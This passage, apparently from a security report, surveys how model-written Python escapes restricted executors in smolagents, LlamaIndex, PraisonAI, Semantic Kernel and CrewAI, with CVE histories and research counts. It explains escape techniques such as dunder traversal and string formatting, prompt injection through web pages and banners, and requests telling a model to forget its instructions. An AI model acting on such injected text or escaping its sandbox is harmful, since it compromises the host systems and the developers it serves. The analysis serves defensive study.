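Two other changes in 1.11.0 replaced blocklists with stricter rules. The executor began refusing any module the developer had not authorised and, by default, all dunder attributes.

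The smolagents team relaxed the rule for modules two versions later. Large packages contain smaller modules, such as `numpy.random` inside numpy. If a developer authorises numpy, the executor can either permit everything inside it except modules on a blocklist, or make the developer list each one. According to the notes for version 1.13.0, the team debated this and chose the blocklist because it was "much more practical", although they knew that listing each module was safer. A developer who authorises a package now relies on the team to have spotted every dangerous module inside it.

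### Four public flaws

Between July 2025 and March 2026, vulnerability databases published four flaws in the executor.

| Identifier | Kind of flaw | Published | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | Permitted functions and modules led to forbidden modules | 27 July 2025 | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | Incomplete check on dunder names | September 2025 | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-2654 | Requests to internal addresses | 18 February 2026 | No fix listed |
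| CVE-2026-4963 | Incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 | 27 March 2026 | No fix listed |

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* also includes a flaw in the library's web-browsing functions, which is unrelated to the executor.

Snyk's *smolagents vulnerabilities* dates version 1.17.0 to 27 May 2025 and version 1.21.0 to 7 August 2025. Both fixes were therefore available before the details became public, so people who updated promptly had some protection. The two flaws from 2026 have public exploits, according to their records, which list no fix.

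### Forbidden modules through permitted functions

CVE-2025-5120 allowed code in smolagents 1.14.0 to take control of the host program using only permitted modules and functions. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* notes that the executor's checks before and during execution were both inadequate.

Miggo, a security company, traced the problem to the way the executor handled functions such as `getattr`. When code accesses an attribute with a dot, as in `random._os`, the executor fetches the value itself and can block a forbidden module. It could also check the value if the code called `getattr` directly. But code can pass `getattr` to another function, such as `map`, which applies a function to each item in a series. Python then makes the calls inside `map`, where the executor can't intercept them.

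The executor checked only the final value of an expression, so code could use a forbidden module partway through and still return an ordinary list. In Miggo's example, code could reach `sys`, which exposes the interpreter's internals, through the permitted `warnings` module. String formatting had got past RestrictedPython's guards in a similar way.

The fix in version 1.17.0 attaches the check to the functions themselves. When code refers to a permitted function by name, the executor now returns a wrapped version that checks every result. The check therefore runs every time `map` calls a wrapped `getattr`. This is a sound repair because the check no longer depends on the executor making the call.

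GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum, while OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives it 7.6.

A researcher using the name superboy-zjc had reported the flaw through huntr, which pays for reports of security flaws, and received $250. At least one other person had found escapes by then. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* page lists a report of escapes from version 1.13.0, marked "informative" with no payment shown, and two more reports of escapes from the executor, both marked as duplicates.

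### Dunder methods

The rule against dunder attributes in version 1.11.0 was meant to stop code from traversing the object graph. Natan Nehorai, a researcher at the software company JFrog, found a way around it, tracked as CVE-2025-9959.

JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) explains that the executor's check on dunder names was incomplete. Nehorai's program first defined a function that did nothing. A function is an object, so it works as a starting point as well as the empty tuple in Batchelder's 2012 demonstration. The program then called dunder methods to get from the function to `object` and searched its subclasses for one that starts other programs.

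Nehorai ran the program in an executor with no added modules and no tools. The program imported nothing, so stricter import settings could not have prevented the escape. An attacker would still have needed a prompt injection to make the model write such code.

The original rule seems to have blocked code from reading dunder attributes but not from calling dunder methods. When Hugging Face announced version 1.21.0, the developers described the improvement as "dunder calls are blocked". An advisory from the security company Aikido (2025) adds that the executor now blocks dunder methods that are not on an allowlist. It can't block all of them because ordinary programs need some, such as `__init__`, which sets up each new object of a class. Aikido lists every version from 0.0.1 to 1.20.0 as vulnerable, so the gap was probably there from the beginning.

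The announcement also said that the executor was "not fully isolated" and told developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. JFrog published its advisory after the fix but still told developers not to use the local executor with smolagents' code-writing agents at all. Instead, it suggested the library's WebAssembly executor, which the reference page for version 1.26.0 no longer lists.

### An incomplete fix

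NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* classifies the next flaw as an incomplete fix of the one Nehorai found. The code for some operations skipped the security check. An interpreter that evaluates a syntax tree needs separate code for each kind of operation in the language, so even a correct check leaves a gap wherever the developers forget to apply it.

RestrictedPython is less prone to this mistake because it rewrites a program's attribute accesses as calls to a few guard functions. In smolagents, anyone who adds or changes an operation has to consider whether the dunder rule applies to it.

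GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) listed no solution as of 21 May 2026. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, which covers a newer version of the library, lists a code-injection flaw in the local executor with no fixed version. This is probably the same flaw, because Snyk's range of affected versions begins with 1.21.0, the version that blocked dunder calls.

The GitLab and Snyk databases list different affected versions. GitLab's range stops at a development version of 1.25.0, so a scanner that relies on it might not flag 1.25.0 or 1.26.0. Snyk's range has no upper limit, so it is safer to use. According to NVD, the vendor did not respond when contacted early about the flaw.

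### Modules that open files and send requests

Code can also do harm without escaping the executor if the developer has permitted a powerful enough module. Ben Williams, who wrote NCC Group's July 2025 analysis, thinks model-written code should be limited to simple logic, sums, text handling and tasks such as calling another agent. In one of his experiments, an agent scanned a test machine and then wrote a short loop that looked up 11 of the machine's programs in a catalogue of known exploits. The loop needed no imports because it only called another agent.

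Williams's experiment also shows how an attack could start. Programs on a network often identify themselves with a line of text called a banner, and he points out that an attacker could put instructions for the agent in it.

His main warning is about `additional_authorized_imports`. Permitting pandas or numpy is risky because both can read and write files, though the danger is less obvious than with `subprocess`, which starts other programs. An example in Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had more than 100,000 sign-ups, permitted pandas, numpy and four other packages without mentioning the risk.

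Williams gave an agent the same six packages and asked it, in plain English, to read Python files likely to contain its own code or secrets, using only permitted packages. He had to insist on the real contents because a model might otherwise invent them. In a second request, he asked the agent to create a new Python file. The requests did not always work, but they got the agent to read and write code on the disk.

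An attacker who can write files in this way might replace part of the agent's program. Python would then run the attacker's code directly, without restrictions, the next time the program started. In the course's example, the agent with the extra packages also manages a second agent, `web_agent`. If `web_agent` read a malicious page, that page could contain the attacker's instructions.

The smolagents developers can't easily fix this, because pandas is meant to read and write files. Williams recommends that developers write a specific tool for each job and build the limits into it. If an agent needs one spreadsheet, for example, the developer can supply a function that returns only the contents of that spreadsheet. Williams considers the local executor acceptable during development but says containers or remote execution are essential in production.

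CVE-2026-2654 is a similar problem with network access. It is a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests for them, often to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. According to Miggo, the flaw arises if a developer permits `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, because the executor doesn't restrict which addresses the code can then contact. Miggo attributes the flaw to the design rather than to any single line of code.

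`requests` is not among the default modules, and Williams had already written that the risk of adding it should be obvious. A developer might still allow it so that an agent can read public websites, without realising that the agent could also read the company's internal ones. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.24.0 as affected and gave no solution as of 14 June 2026, while Snyk lists every version as affected. Developers can avoid the flaw by leaving `requests` off the list and giving the agent a tool that fetches pages only from approved addresses.

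### How the documentation changed

An early version of the Hugging Face guide described the interpreter, then named `LocalPythonInterpreter`, as "designed for security" but "not watertight". The only attacker it described was a model that someone had trained to cause harm, and it called this unlikely if developers chose the model themselves. It did not mention prompt injection.

That guide also reported that the developers had used the interpreter for many purposes "without ever observing any damage". Ordinary use is weak evidence of security, because ordinary users are not trying to escape the interpreter.

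By version 1.13 the guide was more cautious. It called running model-written code locally "inherently risky" and the executor "a first layer of security", and explained that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. A new list of threats included prompt injection, but the guide still claimed that the attacks it described would require someone to have tampered with the model. This contradicted the list, and JFrog later showed that an attacker could escape with a prompt injection alone.

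Hugging Face changed the reference page later than the guide. In version 1.25.0, the reference page still said that the executor's restrictions made it "suitable for running untrusted code", although the guide had said since at least version 1.13 that isolation was the only secure option.

The claim disappeared in version 1.26.0. PyPI dates version 1.24.0 to 16 January 2026, so the change came later in 2026. The reference page now says that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote executor for untrusted code. The project's PyPI page explains that the restrictions "can be bypassed", calls them "best-effort mitigations only", and says that developers must not use the executor as a security boundary. NVD had described CVE-2025-5120 as undermining "the core security boundary" of the library, but under the new wording the executor was never meant to provide one.

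The demonstration on the same page doesn't follow this advice very well. Its agent searches the web to answer the leopard question, so text from strangers can influence the code it writes, but the example doesn't select a sandbox. If the local executor is still the default, as it was in version 1.13, anyone who copies the example will run that code inside the host program.

Developers who use the executor through other software may never see the warning. Hugging Face's *Local Python Executor (enhanced)*, a module under Meta's copyright, describes itself as "a safer wrapper" around `LocalPythonExecutor`. The improvements it describes are better error handling and some debugging tools, which would not stop an escape.

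## The same kind of filter in other agent frameworks

LlamaIndex, PraisonAI, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and CrewAI each checked Python code with its own filter before running it. Researchers got past all four, often by routes already used against pysandbox, RestrictedPython or PALChain. Developers came to depend on these filters in different ways. LlamaIndex's filter had "safe" in its name, and PraisonAI's kept receiving patches. Semantic Kernel's was part of a search feature that did not appear to run code, and CrewAI used its filter whenever a container was unavailable.

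### LlamaIndex and safe_eval

LlamaIndex connects language models to a user's own data. Its pandas query engine answers questions about a table, such as which city in the table has the largest population. The model writes a line of Python that finds the answer with pandas, and the engine runs it. As with PALChain, anyone who can ask a question can influence the code.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023), dated 15 August 2023, records that a remote attacker could run arbitrary code through the engine in version 0.7.13 and earlier. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-148* (2023) lists 0.7.14 as the fixed version, but Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting llama-index package* (2023) lists 0.9.5. OSV's figure may have been an assumption, since it is the next number after the version in the original report. If Snyk is right, a scanner that relied on OSV would have missed every vulnerable release from 0.7.14 up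 to 0.9.5.

LlamaIndex's developers added a wrapper called `safe_eval` to restrict what the model's code could do. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-3098* (10 April 2024), the wrapper did not validate its input well enough, so an attacker could use prompt injection to get around its restrictions and run unauthorised code. The demonstration created a file on the system. GitLab calls the flaw a bypass of the one from 2023.

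A developer who found `safe_eval` in the source code could reasonably have concluded that someone had already dealt with the danger of `eval`. The name implied more safety than Python's maintainers now promise for `literal_eval`, which is far more limited.

The first advisory covers the `llama-index` package and the second covers `llama-index-core`, so someone who checked only the original package name would miss the second advisory.

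### Five ways past PraisonAI's checks

PraisonAI is a framework for building teams of agents. Its `execute_code` tool runs Python for them, by default in a separate process. This keeps the code away from the host program's objects, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3533* (2026) notes that the process has no resource limits and no filter on its requests to the operating system. Code that gets past PraisonAI's checks inside Python can therefore still run commands on the machine and read any file or access key available to that process. Security depends almost entirely on those checks, as it would if the code ran in the host program.

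PraisonAI advertised three layers of protection:

- a check of the syntax tree for forbidden names;
- a reduced set of built-ins, with a guarded version of `getattr`;
- a search of the source text for forbidden patterns.

The default mode skipped the text search. Only the direct mode, which does not start a separate process, had all three.

In the first half of 2026, researchers published five ways past these checks. CVE-2026-34938, which received the maximum CVSS score of 10, exploited the guarded `getattr`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-484* (2026), the guard tested an attribute's name with the string method `startswith`. But Python lets programmers define their own string types and change how their methods work. Untrusted code could pass in a string with its own `startswith`, which the guard would run and which always gave a harmless answer. A guard can prevent this by accepting only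 Python's built-in string type. Pedroni's 2003 attack on restricted mode similarly had a trusted method read an attribute of an object that untrusted code had prepared.

The next flaw came from keeping two blocklists. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026), dated 8 April, reports that the direct mode blocked more than 30 attribute names and the default mode only 11. Code could use four of the missing names to get from a caught error to a stack frame, then to the caller's frame and its full set of built-ins. Participants in the 2013 challenge had also escaped from pysandbox through stack frames. PraisonAI's developers evidently knew that the four attributes were dangerous, because the direct mode blocked them all. They fixed the flaw in version 1.5.115 of `praisonaiagents`, the package that contains the tool.

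The longer list also failed, because the direct mode's filter checked for forbidden attributes only where the code used a dot, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-40158*. Code could instead call `__getattribute__`, which takes the attribute's name as a string. LangChain's developers had added this method to PALChain's blocklist two years earlier. PraisonAI's developers fixed the flaw in version 4.5.128 of the main `praisonai` package.

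On 29 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) described a bypass that worked despite the patches for all three earlier flaws. The default mode gave untrusted code a short list of harmless functions, including `print` and `len`. These were Python's real functions, and in CPython each has a `__self__` attribute that refers to the module it belongs to. That module also contains the built-ins PraisonAI had removed, such as `open` and `__import__`. The blocklist did not include `__self__`.

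OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026) describes three other gaps that the same attack used:

- The filter did not block `vars`, a function that returns an object's contents as a dictionary.
- It recognised a forbidden function only when the code called it by its plain name, so it missed a call through an attribute or a dictionary entry.
- It searched each piece of text in the program for forbidden names, but missed a name that the program assembled from several pieces.

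The immediate fix was to add `__self__` to the list. The report also suggested checking for strings joined with a plus sign. That would catch the demonstration, but Python has many other ways to build a string, such as reversing one or cutting a section out of a longer one.

The report concludes that sandboxes of this kind are "fundamentally insecure" and that "each patch introduces a new bypass opportunity". The second claim is slightly too strong, because the later holes in PraisonAI's sandbox existed before the patches. Each patch closed the most recently reported route and left the others open, and maintainers could not tell from a successful patch how many remained.

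A further report on 18 June, GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026), shows that string formatting could read every attribute on PraisonAI's blocklist. Formatting bypassed the guarded `getattr`, as it had bypassed RestrictedPython's guards until 2023, and names assembled at run time again got past the syntax-tree check. Formatting could also read `__self__` despite the fix from May.

This flaw scored lower, at 6.5, because formatting returns only text, not an object the code could call. Kai Aizen, the researcher who reported it, did not claim to have found a way to run commands, and estimated that the score would rise to about 8.8 if someone found one. Aizen suggested either blocking the formatting methods, which would also break harmless programs, or replacing Python's string type with a stricter version. Aizen's other suggestion was to stop claiming that the mode was secure and tell users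 to set up a sandbox outside Python, which Aizen thought matched the protection the mode already provided.

PraisonAI also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on analysing code. A person must approve each use of `execute_code`, which the framework classes as a critical risk, unless an environment variable turns approval off. According to OSV, PraisonAI sets this variable in its fully automatic mode, in its launchers for chat bots, and in the workflow that sorts the project's own bug reports. Approval is therefore off in some of the places where it is most needed, because bots and bug trackers receive text from strangers.

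Developers also have to work out which version number applies to them. GitLab lists the May flaw under `praisonai` and gives 4.6.40 as the fixed version, although the vulnerable code is in `praisonaiagents`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) gives 1.6.40 as the corresponding version of `praisonaiagents`. That version was still vulnerable to the formatting attack, which version 1.6.59 fixed.

### Semantic Kernel's hotel search

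PraisonAI's users could at least see from the name `execute_code` that the tool ran code. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source agent framework, had a similar flaw in its search function. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the problem with a hotel-finding agent that kept its records in an in-memory vector store, a database that finds entries similar in meaning to the request.

When a user typed "Find hotels in Paris", the agent worked as follows:

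1. The model called the search tool with `city` set to "Paris".
2. The framework inserted that value into a template, which produced the text `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. This function returns true for any record whose city is Paris.
3. A validator checked the syntax tree of this text.
4. The framework passed the text to `eval`, which turned it into a working function.
5. The framework used the function to select the hotels in Paris, then compared those hotels with the request by meaning.

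The model supplied only the name of a city, and the framework wrote the code around it without checking the name for quotation marks. If the name contained one, Python would treat the text before the mark as the city and the text after it as code. An attacker who could influence the agent's input could therefore have the model search for a "city" that was mostly Python. Microsoft compares this with the early days of web security, when programs put visitors' text directly into database queries.

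The developers had expected someone to try this. Their validator accepted only a single lambda, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. It also searched the syntax tree for dangerous names such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. The framework removed Python's built-ins before running the code.

Microsoft's researchers got past all of these defenses. A lambda can contain any expression, so the injected code passed the first test as long as it stayed inside the lambda. The blocklist lacked several names that the attack needed, including the method that loaded the operating-system module. The code didn't need the removed built-ins, because it started from a tuple and followed the object graph, much as in Batchelder's demonstration. A single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent, and an attacker could have started any other program in the same way.

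Microsoft describes another gap that the attack did not use. The validator ignored square brackets, and Microsoft writes that code could have used them to read a blocked attribute. Square brackets in Python normally fetch an item, such as a dictionary entry, rather than an attribute, but Python keeps the contents of modules and classes in dictionaries, so brackets can reach those too.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), dated 19 February, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.9 and lists all versions of the Python package before 1.39.4 as affected. It links to a patch that blocks dangerous attribute names. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* describes only a new blocklist in its analysis of this patch. A blocklist alone would be the same kind of repair that PALChain and PraisonAI received.

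In May, however, Microsoft described a fix with four parts. The validator now has an allowlist for kinds of syntax-tree node, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and another for functions. The only bare name that code may use is the one for the record (`x` in the hotel example). The fourth part is the blocklist of attributes. The patch that Miggo analysed contains only this blocklist, so the developers presumably made the other changes separately.

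The allowlists are the more promising part. A search filter only needs to compare a few fields with a few values, so its developers can forbid most of Python without making the filter less useful. An agent that writes whole programs needs much more of the language. No bypass of the new validator seems to be public. Still, the default filter did not need `eval`. The framework already had the field name and the value to look for, so it could have compared them with each record directly.

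An attack could work only if the agent used the search tool with the in-memory store in its default configuration and the attacker had a way to influence the agent's input. GitLab's advisory recommends against using the in-memory store in production, so few agents may have been exposed, but their developers had little reason to suspect that a hotel search could run Python.

Updating the package also does not show whether someone has already used the flaw. Microsoft advises developers to work out when they ran a vulnerable version, then check whether the agent started any unexpected programs or network connections during that time.

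### A file transfer out of the container

Microsoft published a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592, that did not involve a filter. A plugin ran the model's Python in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud, and helper functions on the host moved files in and out of the container. In the .NET version of the framework, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call, which let the model choose any location on the host for the downloaded file.

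An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent write a harmful script inside the container, where it could not affect the host. The agent could then download the script to the host, into the folder of programs that Windows starts when someone signs in. The container worked correctly throughout. A related flaw in the upload function, which also affected the Python version, let the agent copy private files such as access keys from the host into the container.

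In version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, the developers removed the download function from the model's list of tools and added a check on file locations for programs that still call the function directly. The protection is optional for uploads.

### CrewAI's fallback from Docker

The Code Interpreter Tool in CrewAI, another framework for teams of agents, was also meant to run model-written Python in a Docker container. If the tool could not reach Docker, it ran the code in a restricted interpreter called SandboxPython. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported that code could escape from this fallback.

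CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), released on 30 March, lists four flaws, two of which concern the fallback. One of these, CVE-2026-2275, arose because SandboxPython's blocklist of modules did not include `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python programs call functions written in C. Those functions can interact with the operating system directly, so removing Python built-ins does not restrict them. An allowlist of modules, like the one in `rexec`, would have blocked `ctypes` unless someone had deliberately added it.

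CVE-2026-2287 concerns the switch from Docker to a weaker environment. CERT Coordination Center writes that CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked at the start of every execution. The two accounts are largely compatible, because when the check failed, the tool ran the code in the weaker environment instead of refusing to run it.

CrewAI pointed out that its documentation described the fallback, but acknowledged that the switch was silent and that users might expect Docker to protect them throughout. A developer could test an agent with Docker and then put it on a public website. If Docker later crashed, the agent would keep answering questions and the developer might not notice, so they would have no reason to check the documentation.

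The alternative is to fail closed and run no code until Docker is available again. The agent then can't do part of its job, which is inconvenient, but the developer learns that something is wrong.

Both fallback flaws affected only developers who had enabled code execution in an agent's settings or added the Code Interpreter Tool themselves. The other two flaws were in a tool for loading JSON files, which could read any file on the server, and in CrewAI's search tools, which could fetch pages from internal addresses. CERT Coordination Center attributes only CVE-2026-2275 directly to the Code Interpreter Tool, although SecurityWeek reported that all four flaws depended on it. Developers who responded by turning the interpreter off would still have had the flaws in the file loader and the search tools.

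CERT notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026, and the company's plans changed during the disclosure. At first, CrewAI planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the blocklist, and said it was considering clearer warnings, better documentation and an option to fail closed. The longer blocklist alone would have left SandboxPython in use, and it would have been safe only if the list included every dangerous module.

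By 20 May, CrewAI had removed the Code Interpreter Tool, including its Docker mode and SandboxPython. It deprecated the setting that enabled code execution and told developers to use an external sandbox, such as E2B or Daytona. To address the other two flaws, it added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. Setting an environment variable permits unsafe paths.

Newer versions of CrewAI no longer contain the filter, but older ones do, and the public records are little help in identifying them. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2275* lists only version 1.0 as affected. CERT still states in the main text of its note that no complete patch is available, while CrewAI states on the same page that current releases fix everything, without giving a version number. Developers can tell whether they still have the filter by checking whether their installed copy of CrewAI contains the Code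 Interpreter Tool.

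## How common the escapes are and how severe

Several research teams have counted security flaws in software built around language models. Many of the flaws let an attacker run Python on the host. Where the data show whether the affected program had a filter to escape, most had none, and their developers had passed the model's code straight to `exec` or `eval`.

### Tracing calls back from exec

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, carried out the first large survey. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running code on a machine from across a network. The researchers examined 11 frameworks with a tool they named LLMSmith, which starts from functions that run code, such as `exec` and `eval`, and works backwards:

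1. It searches the framework's source for files that mention the dangerous function.
2. It maps which functions call which in those files, and so finds the caller.
3. It repeats the search for that caller, and continues until it reaches a function that application developers use directly.

In LangChain, for example, the tool traced `exec` back to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, a function developers use to build agents that analyse tables. A question typed into such an application could therefore end up as code that `exec` runs.

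LLMSmith found 51 of these call chains. It does not check whether an attacker can control what reaches the end of a chain, so the researchers tested each one by hand. They could run arbitrary code through 44 of them and reported 20 vulnerabilities. Ten of the 11 frameworks had at least one. The exception, Auto-GPT, ran model-written code in Docker containers.

Few of the frameworks in the list of vulnerabilities had tried to restrict the code. In eleven of the 20 entries, including PALChain's original flaw, the framework ran code without any check. In three others, the attacker supplied the code directly or in a file, so the model did not have to write it.

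Only six entries involved a restriction that failed. One was a way around LlamaIndex's fix for its pandas query engine. The other five were in PandasAI and Pandas-llm, two tools for asking questions about tables. PandasAI's developers had limited the keywords and functions that the model's code could use, but the researchers escaped through Python's class hierarchy, as in Batchelder's demonstration.

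### Sixteen live applications

The researchers also tested applications that were already online. They searched GitHub for projects that called any of six vulnerable functions, and searched app directories for similar products. This gave them 51 applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without.

A model can make up a plausible result without running any code, so Liu and colleagues first asked the applications for answers that are very hard to guess, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications answered correctly. The researchers ran commands on the servers of 16 applications and attacked the database of another. They could take lasting control of 14 servers, four of them with full administrator rights.

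The overall success rate, 17 out of 51, is a poor estimate of the rate for AI applications in general. The researchers picked applications that were likely to use vulnerable functions, which raised the rate, but 13 of the applications were broken and ten could not run code, which lowered it. It is more useful to compare the 20 applications that appeared to run code with the 16 that let the researchers run commands. The two numbers are close, so few of the applications that ran model-written code had effective protection.

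A plain request worked on seven of the 16. Another seven required getting past the developer's instructions or the model's tendency to refuse, for instance by telling the model to forget its earlier instructions. Only two required bypassing restrictions on the code itself. Long prompt templates gave some accidental protection, because the attacker's short request had less effect among detailed instructions about the table.

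### Testing agents with prompts

A different team, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested 20 open-source agents, each with a web service and more than 1,000 GitHub stars, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, which looks for flaws by trying many different inputs. Agents take input in ordinary language, so AgentFuzz has a language model write the requests.

AgentFuzz first finds the places where an agent calls a dangerous function. A language model then writes a request that should lead the agent there, using the names of the surrounding classes and methods, which usually describe what the code is for. AgentFuzz runs the agent, measures how close it came to the dangerous call, and rewrites the request. Once a request reaches the call, the tool inserts something harmless, such as an instruction to print the number 1, and checks whether it arrives as code.

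One agent in the study had a document search tool. If the search text contained a certain label, the tool passed whatever followed the label to `eval`. As with Semantic Kernel's hotel search, a user would have had no reason to think the search ran Python.

AgentFuzz checked 828 calls to dangerous functions and found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents. Liu and colleagues then exploited all 34 on their own servers. Many had nothing to do with running Python:

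| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Python code passed to `eval` or `exec` | 13 |
| Requests to addresses the attacker chooses | 10 |
| Operating-system commands | 5 |
| Database queries | 4 |
| Text templates that can run code | 2 |

Six of the 13 Python flaws were in one agent, Bisheng. Only two of the 13, in TaskWeaver and AgentScope, required a sandbox bypass. Developers often relied on instructions to the model instead. TaskWeaver, for example, prompted its planner to reject requests with potential security risks.

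The team also ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents. It found ten of the flaws but raised 332 false alarms, often because an attacker could not control the value that reached the dangerous function. The 20 vulnerabilities in the earlier survey are still valid, because those researchers checked them by hand. But the number of call chains in a framework is a poor guide to how many flaws it has.

AgentFuzz missed some flaws too. The team reviewed 83 randomly chosen calls that the tool had passed as safe and found one vulnerable. At that rate, the tool would have missed about ten flaws across all the agents, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

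Four of the 83 calls had checks that worked. One of these, in Bisheng, allowed only certain numbers to reach `eval`. A filter can work when the permitted input is this narrow. For calculators, the paper recommends NumExpr's `evaluate` as a safer alternative to `eval`, but doesn't mention that `evaluate` itself calls `eval`.

### Counting published vulnerabilities

Other researchers have started from vulnerability databases, which offer larger samples but less detail about each flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Five researchers read the reports to judge whether each attack depended on a language model, and kept 116 vulnerabilities for a dataset called LiLCVE. Of these, 41 needed the model to take part in the attack, and the other 75 were conventional flaws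 in software that uses models.

In 20 of the 41, the model produced code or an expression that the program then ran. The paper gives the original flaw in LangChain's LLMMathChain as an example of model-written code reaching a dangerous function. Its categories do not separate programs that had a filter from programs that ran everything, so we can't tell from LiLCVE how many of the 20 were escapes.

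In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small group. They attributed 11 of 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects, about 2%, to prompt injection that led to code or commands being run. The 20 cases in LiLCVE are less than 1% of the 2,888 that Ma and colleagues started with. Most flaws in AI software are familiar ones, such as letting a user read files outside the intended folder.

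The samples overlap, so adding these totals would count some flaws more than once. LlamaIndex's 2023 flaw, for instance, appears in both the LLMSmith survey and the study of 529 vulnerabilities.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, found by searching for terms related to language models. Code injection was the most common type of weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored objects, with 22 each.

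Not all of those 24 cases involve model-written Python; one is a template flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing library. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model took part in the attack, so Shifat and colleagues read and labeled a sample of 100. Eighteen involved prompt injection and 20 involved giving a model too much authority, but neither category separates out cases where Python ran inside the host program. The researchers found no new types of coding error specific to language models.

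Flaws that depend on a model are rare in these samples, but they tend to receive high scores. In LiLCVE, 21 of the 41 (51.2%) are critical, with a CVSS score of at least 9. Among the Python packages in the GitHub study, 31 of 162 advisories (about 19%) were critical. The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect a higher share in a group where nearly half the flaws let an attacker run code.

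### One flaw with three scores

The scores depend on assumptions. CVE-2025-5120, the smolagents flaw in which permitted functions led to forbidden modules, has three different scores. OSV, which collects records from other databases, lists it twice. The entry under the CVE number has huntr's score of 7.6, while *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), taken from the Python package index's advisory database, has 9.9. GitLab scores the flaw 10.

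The two OSV entries describe the flaw in almost identical words. Both rate it as exploitable over a network, without an account and without much difficulty, and they give the same ratings for harm. Their ratings differ only on user interaction and scope.

User interaction means that somebody other than the attacker has to take part. Scope is about whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that the vulnerable component controls. The CVSS formula gives these results for the four combinations:

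| User interaction | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 7.6 |
| None | Unchanged | 8.6 |
| Required | Changed | 8.8 |
| None | Changed | 9.9 |

The formula adds a number for ease of attack to a number for harm and rounds the result up. If the attack needs a user to take part, the ease-of-attack number is 2.84 instead of 3.89. If the scope changes, the harm number rises from 4.70 to 5.27, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08. The scorer's choices on these two points move the flaw from "high" to "critical", so the number of critical flaws in a dataset depends partly on whose scores the researchers used.

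On this version of the scale, a score of 10 also requires higher ratings for harm. There is a good case for higher ratings, because an attacker who can run any code can read every file and every access key available to the host program. Both OSV entries nevertheless rate the loss of confidentiality as low. Setting all three harm ratings to high would increase the lowest score from 7.6 to 8.8.

The OSV entries also list different affected versions. The entry with the lower score lists only 1.14.0, the version named in the original report, while the other lists every version before 1.17.0. A scanner that used only the first entry would not warn someone running 1.16.

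### Does prompt injection need a user?

The case for counting user interaction is strongest when the agent runs on the user's own computer. An attacker can put instructions on a web page, but they have no effect until the user starts the agent and gives it a task that leads it to that page. The user unknowingly takes part in the attack, much like someone who opens a malicious document.

With a public chatbot, by contrast, the attacker types the request, the model writes the code and the server runs it, so nobody else has to do anything. The same is true of an agent that automatically reads incoming emails or bug reports. Under CVSS, the model's actions don't count as user interaction, because the term refers only to people.

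smolagents is a library, and developers can use it in either way. The guidance for CVSS 3.1 tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case when they score a library, which supports the higher score.

### Is the host program in scope?

If a restricted interpreter is a sandbox, code that escapes it has crossed from one protected area into another, and the scope has changed. Analysts usually treat escapes from virtual machines this way. The opposing argument is that the smolagents executor runs in the host program's process with the host program's permissions. On that view, there was no separate area to escape from, and the damage stays within the component that was already vulnerable.

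The second argument is more accurate about the technology, but it is hard to reconcile with the lower-scoring entry. That entry says the flaw undermines the "core security boundary" for untrusted code, yet rates the scope as unchanged. If the executor was a boundary, an escape to the host should count as a change of scope.

Published scores for CVE-2026-4963, the incomplete fix for dunder methods, range from 2.1 to 10. They come from different versions of CVSS, so they are not directly comparable. Version 4.0 replaced the scope rating with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. It also distinguishes passive from active user interaction and allows a lower score if there is demonstration code but no known attack. A developer deciding whether to act would learn more by checking whether strangers can influence the agent's input and what the host program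 can reach.

### When the maker disclaims the boundary

Some maintainers would say that a bypass of this kind is not a vulnerability. If a project has warned that its filter can be bypassed, as LangChain and Hugging Face have, a bypass is only an example of a known limitation. Giving each one a CVE identifier may lead users to think that installing the "fixed" version solves the problem.

These flaws are still worth recording for practical reasons. Many developers never read the warnings but use security scanners that check vulnerability databases. The executor was also the default in smolagents, so people could depend on it without choosing to. If a disclaimer were enough to rule out a vulnerability, a maker could lower its vulnerability count by editing the documentation without changing the code.

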